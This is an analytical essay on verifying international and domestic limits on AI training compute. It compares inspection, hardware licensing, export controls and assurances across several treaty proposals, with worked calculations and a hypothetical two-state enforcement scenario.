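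Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the analogy between AI sabotage and nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but nobody agrees what level of AI progress should trigger an attack, and rivals can't reliably see when a project reaches it. Sabotage might also do no more than delay the project. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms. That objection has become stronger as the compute needed for a given capability has fallen.

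Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines. This is true, but in many of those cases governments had more time to resolve their doubts. If the largest site can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, a rival might have to decide within hours whether to attack on incomplete evidence. A state that expected such an attack would have reason to hide and scatter its chips, which would make its promises harder to check.

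Sabotage also can't be undone after a false alarm, whereas a government can reopen a cloud account. The threat of sabotage may deter a state from making an open bid for dominance if it doubts it could finish in time. But sabotage is a poor way to enforce ordinary limits on training, because after a small or doubtful breach the other side would have to choose between an act of war and doing nothing.

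## How the four instruments compare and combine

States and companies that want to work together to limit AI have to choose how much to rely on each instrument. The table compares the four instruments as they stood at the end of 2026.

| | Assurances | Transparency | Shared control | Restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it prevents | Races that start only from mistrust | Undetected cheating, if inspectors look in the right places | Forbidden runs on chips that have the mechanism | Growth in the target's compute |
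| What it reveals | Whatever the promiser chooses | Anything from chip locations to the work the chips do | Little with plain licences, more if chips must report their work | Who bought chips from whom |
| How fast it acts | At once | Days to weeks | When the current licence expires | Minutes for rented chips, years for chips already sold |
| Whether it can be undone | Yes, at any time | Access can end, but inspectors can't forget what they saw | Yes, with a new licence | Yes, unless the target has found other suppliers |
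| Whose consent it needs | The promiser's | The owner's, except for satellites and spying | Every party's at the start, then enough signatories' to keep the chips running | The suppliers', not the target's |
| How ready it is | In use | Counts and location checks partly in use; workload checks in testing | Firmware licences about a year away; nobody has built chips that several states control | In use |

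### Where one instrument can replace another

Inspection can replace shared control wherever a rival has time to discover a forbidden run and respond before it ends. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. The largest site that inspection can handle alone is therefore

number of H100s = 2.9 million ÷ days needed to detect, confirm and respond

Inspection is enough for sites of up to about 207,000 H100s if the whole process takes 14 days, and for sites of nearly a million if the parties can do it in three. They could require shared control only at the few larger sites, which would avoid giving a rival a veto over every hospital's and bank's AI. But this size limit falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a 14-day process would cover sites of only about 35,000 H100s a year later.

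Restricting a state's access to chips can also replace some inspection. A state with only 5,000 H100s needs nineteen months for the run, so its rivals have little need to read its job logs. The chip count becomes more important, though, because they have to be sure that the state has only 5,000.

### Where they depend on one another

Sanctions require evidence of a breach that can convince governments other than the one that found it. The United States cannot cut off a country's chip supply without help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and it may be unwilling to show them an intercepted message. An inspectors' report is much more useful if all these governments have agreed in advance to accept it.

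Shared control doesn't remove the need for inspection either. A licence with two signatures restricts only the chips designed to require it, so the parties still need a registry that identifies those chips and inspectors to look for tampering.

Restricted access and transparency can work against each other. Chinese companies that own smuggled chips could not declare them without admitting how they got them. Washington could also use a full register to find gaps in its embargo. A government that wants both a tight embargo and an honest declaration from the same rival will probably have to give up part of the embargo. At a minimum, it could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips and promise not to use the inspectors' findings to enforce export controls.

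### Four proposed mixes

Proposals to cap compute by treaty date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Later proposals vary widely in strictness. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name a limit above which training would be illegal, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A thousand H100s can reach the lowest limit in 29 days, and reaching the highest in the same time would take a million.

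*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty and the strictest of the four instruments. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a halt, perhaps for decades, until developers can build such systems safely. The table compares their draft with the three proposals discussed earlier.

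| | Main rule | Transparency | Shared control | Restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; owners register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Constant monitoring on site, and inspections at short notice | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | No chips for states outside the treaty |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A ceiling for regulators to set, with 10^25 FLOP as an example | Registries of chips and parts; identity checks on cloud customers | Licences and compute caps in the hardware | Export controls and production quotas |
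| Belfield | National rules for runs above 10^26 FLOP, a figure that would rise | Usage reports and audits, later inspections | A joint project among US allies | Advanced chips only for states that pass inspection |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None; a menu of agreements | Checks on workloads through a neutral data centre | Pooled resources | Chips as something to share under conditions |

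All four include assurances in the form of laws or public commitments. They differ in which instrument does most of the work.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on transparency. Owners could keep their chips, but any cluster above the limit would have to be in a declared building, where inspectors could switch it off if they couldn't tell what it was doing. Members would normally get approval to sell chips to each other, so a rival that joined would escape the embargo. This is a sensible way to avoid the conflict between embargoes and honest declarations.

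*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls its plan a "Compute Pause Button" and relies mainly on hardware. A regulator would renew chip licences almost automatically in normal times and withhold them in an emergency. Unlike inspection, this would also stop hidden chips, provided they had the mechanism. Koopmanschap and Barten found no policy in the plan for detecting hidden clusters, though it briefly mentions satellites and energy monitoring. The paper also proposes limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that owners can't combine them for a large run. But it cites Google DeepMind research that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which makes that limit much less useful.

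Belfield would use access to chips as both reward and penalty. An international agency would set safety standards and check whether states met them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the few countries that make advanced chips would export them only to states that passed. A state that failed could qualify again later, and it couldn't rely on a stockpile for long because chips soon go out of date. American export controls in 2026 lacked this link to AI commitments. The agreement would put the most pressure on countries that import all their chips, such as the Gulf states. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first, so the plan postpones the hardest case. Belfield also concedes that large gains in algorithmic efficiency would weaken the case for all of these institutions.

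The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rates kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them. It thinks states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, but not yet one that limits what data centres compute. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to develop, far less time than new chips would. Based on these ratings, it may make sense for states to start with a small joint project while engineers build the equipment needed to verify a training limit.

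### Checking the 16-chip limit

The draft treaty allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% of peak speed, they do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so the time they need to reach the banned level is

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 156 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed. Their figure is safer because a cheater would choose the faster format. Either figure is long enough to deter most people, but both would shrink if algorithms kept improving. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would need, two years after the treaty began, to train a model as capable as one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start.

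| Yearly efficiency gain | At 16 bits and 40% | At 8 bits and 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 years | 2 years |
| 3 times, as Scher and colleagues assume | 6½ months | 81 days |
| 6 times | 50 days | 20 days |

This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number. But a few people with ordinary computers can come up with a useful idea, so the research ban would be harder to verify than the limit on chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that if AI systems could do much of the research themselves, the parties would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By Amodei's account, AI systems were already helping to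 build their successors in 2026, so this problem probably already exists.

The treaty's dispute procedure can also take longer than a run that reaches the treaty's compute limit. A suspected state has five days to explain itself, and inspectors then get access within 24 hours of a decision to send them. In those six days, about 4,800 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would arrive too late at any larger hidden site unless they had found it before the run began.

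A more basic problem is that a council, initially just the United States and China, must agree unanimously before any such inspection. Under the draft, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The state best placed to hide a large project could therefore veto the strongest means of exposing it, though both countries would still have their own intelligence agencies.

### One agreement from start to finish

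Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A has 2 million H100s and B has 500,000. Each has 300,000 at one site and the rest at smaller sites.

**Opening declarations.** Each government passes a law, explains why the limit is in its own interest, and lists its chips within 120 days, the period in the draft treaty. At this stage the parties have only assurances, which could fail if definitions are loose. For example, a developer might use 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and as much again for reinforcement learning, then call them separate runs to stay under the limit. A and B therefore count all the training behind a model's weights. Inspectors can't check the history of models that existed before the agreement, so further training of those models has a lower limit. Scher and colleagues set theirs at a tenth of the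 main limit.

**Counting existing chips.** The parties now use transparency. Factory and sales records show that B has acquired 520,000 chips. B declares 500,000 and shows inspectors the remains of 12,000 more, which leaves 8,000 missing. The missing chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, so A can accept the gap for now, but not for long, because after a year of sixfold progress the same chips could train an equally capable model in two months. The count could also miss smuggled chips that appear in nobody's records, which is the reason for an amnesty.

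**Routine checks.** At most sites, inspectors check random serial numbers, time the chips' replies and re-run samples of declared work. The two largest sites need stricter checks, since 300,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about ten days. Inspectors from both states work there permanently. The states share control without needing special chips, because a large training job can't start until both states have signed for it, and either can have the power to the training halls cut. This arrangement could fail if one side refused to sign because of an unrelated quarrel, so the agreement exempts chips that serve customers.

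**An unexplained cluster.** Nine months later, A's satellites spot new cooling equipment on an old textile mill in B. The mill appears to draw 12 MW, enough for about 12,000 H100s, which could complete the run in eight months. Only 8,000 chips were missing, so either some of the power goes to something else or the count was wrong. B replies within five days that the mill is a cryptocurrency mine. A must again rely on B's assurance, which may well be true, because such mines also draw steady power all day.

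**A challenge inspection** is a visit at short notice to a site that one party suspects, so the instrument is again transparency. To avoid the veto in the draft treaty, A and B decide that an inspection goes ahead unless both governments agree to cancel it. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires three-quarters of its executive council to stop an inspection. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so having the right doesn't mean that governments will dare to use it. The draft treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would discourage harassment.

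B has 24 hours to open the mill to inspectors, while observers watch the gates. If the mill holds 12,000 H100s in 1,500 eight-chip servers, B would have to get more than one server a minute past the observers to empty it in time. Erasing the data would be far easier. A and B therefore agree that having any undeclared cluster is a breach, so that inspectors don't have to prove what it trained.

**A refusal.** B says the mill contains military equipment and keeps the inspectors out. This proves less than it seems to. Suppose A had put the chance of a secret AI cluster at 5%. Suppose also that a guilty state would refuse entry 90% of the time, and an innocent one 20% of the time because it had other secrets to protect. After a refusal, the chance of a secret cluster is

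(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 19%

If A penalized B for refusing, it would be punishing an innocent state four times out of five. A does better to offer a restricted visit, in which B covers its military equipment and inspectors examine only the power supply and the racks. If an innocent state would refuse that offer only 2% of the time, a second refusal is much stronger evidence of guilt. Replacing 20% with 2% in the formula gives a 70% chance that B is guilty. The figures are invented, but they show why inspectors should make an offer that an honest state can accept before anyone imposes a penalty.

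### A graded response

A and B agreed in advance on what would happen next:

| Day | Response | Instrument | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A asks for an explanation | Assurance | A convincing answer |
| 6 | A calls a challenge inspection | Transparency | B opens the mill |
| 7 | A offers a restricted visit and inspects B's other sites more often | Transparency | B accepts the visit |
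| 21 | Suppliers stop delivering chips, and cloud companies suspend B's accounts | Restricted access | B admits inspectors |
| 51 | A's inspectors stop signing for new training at B's largest site | Shared control | B admits inspectors |
| 81 | A may exceed the limit itself | The assurance lapses | Both sides return to the agreement |

Each penalty before the last ends as soon as B lets the inspectors in, so B always has a reason to comply. If inspectors then find a secret cluster, B must register the chips and move them to a monitored site.

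The sequence takes 81 days, about a third of the time that 12,000 H100s need for the run, so it would finish before the run does even if the run had begun five months before the satellites detected anything. If the mill held 100,000 H100s, the run would take 29 days and the same timetable would be too slow. The parties should tie the deadlines to the suspected size of the cluster. For 100,000 chips, the whole sequence would have to take about ten days.

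Several steps could still fail. Stopping deliveries hardly hurts a state that makes its own chips, and suppliers may be slow to give up sales. If B finishes the run before surrendering its chips, it can keep a copy of the weights. The last step, permitting A to exceed the limit too, restores the balance if A mainly feared falling behind. But if both states feared what a larger model might do, it allows a second dangerous run.

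Scher and colleagues would go much further. After sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, their draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members would promise not to treat these as provocations. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent, and that states would act in self-defence regardless of a treaty's terms. But a government whose data centre had been bombed would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. For the mill, a strike would also be a reckless response to a 70% suspicion when months still remain.

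### The same deal between two companies

If the parties are two companies in one country, the limit can be a law, and almost every step becomes easier. A false declaration to a regulator can be a crime. The regulator can compare each company's list of chips with invoices from chipmakers, cloud providers and electricity companies, which have little reason to lie on the company's behalf. Hiding a cluster is also harder for a company than for a state, because a company doesn't control the planning office or the police.

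An unexplained site would lead to a warrant instead of a diplomatic crisis. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business objects, but can get one without evidence of a particular violation. A company that refused entry despite the warrant would be in contempt of court.

Penalties are also easier to increase in steps. The regulator can start with a fine and cut the company's training capacity only if that fails. It can also penalise careless middlemen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Belfield would go further and let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight from the start.

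Courts can also delay enforcement, because a company could ask a judge to suspend an order while it appealed, and finish the training run in the meantime. To prevent this, the law would have to let regulators stop a suspected run before the dispute was settled, and compensate the company if they were wrong. A company might also train abroad, where the warrant doesn't apply. And the government might be lenient with a company it saw as its best hope against a foreign rival, so the domestic deal would then depend on the international one.
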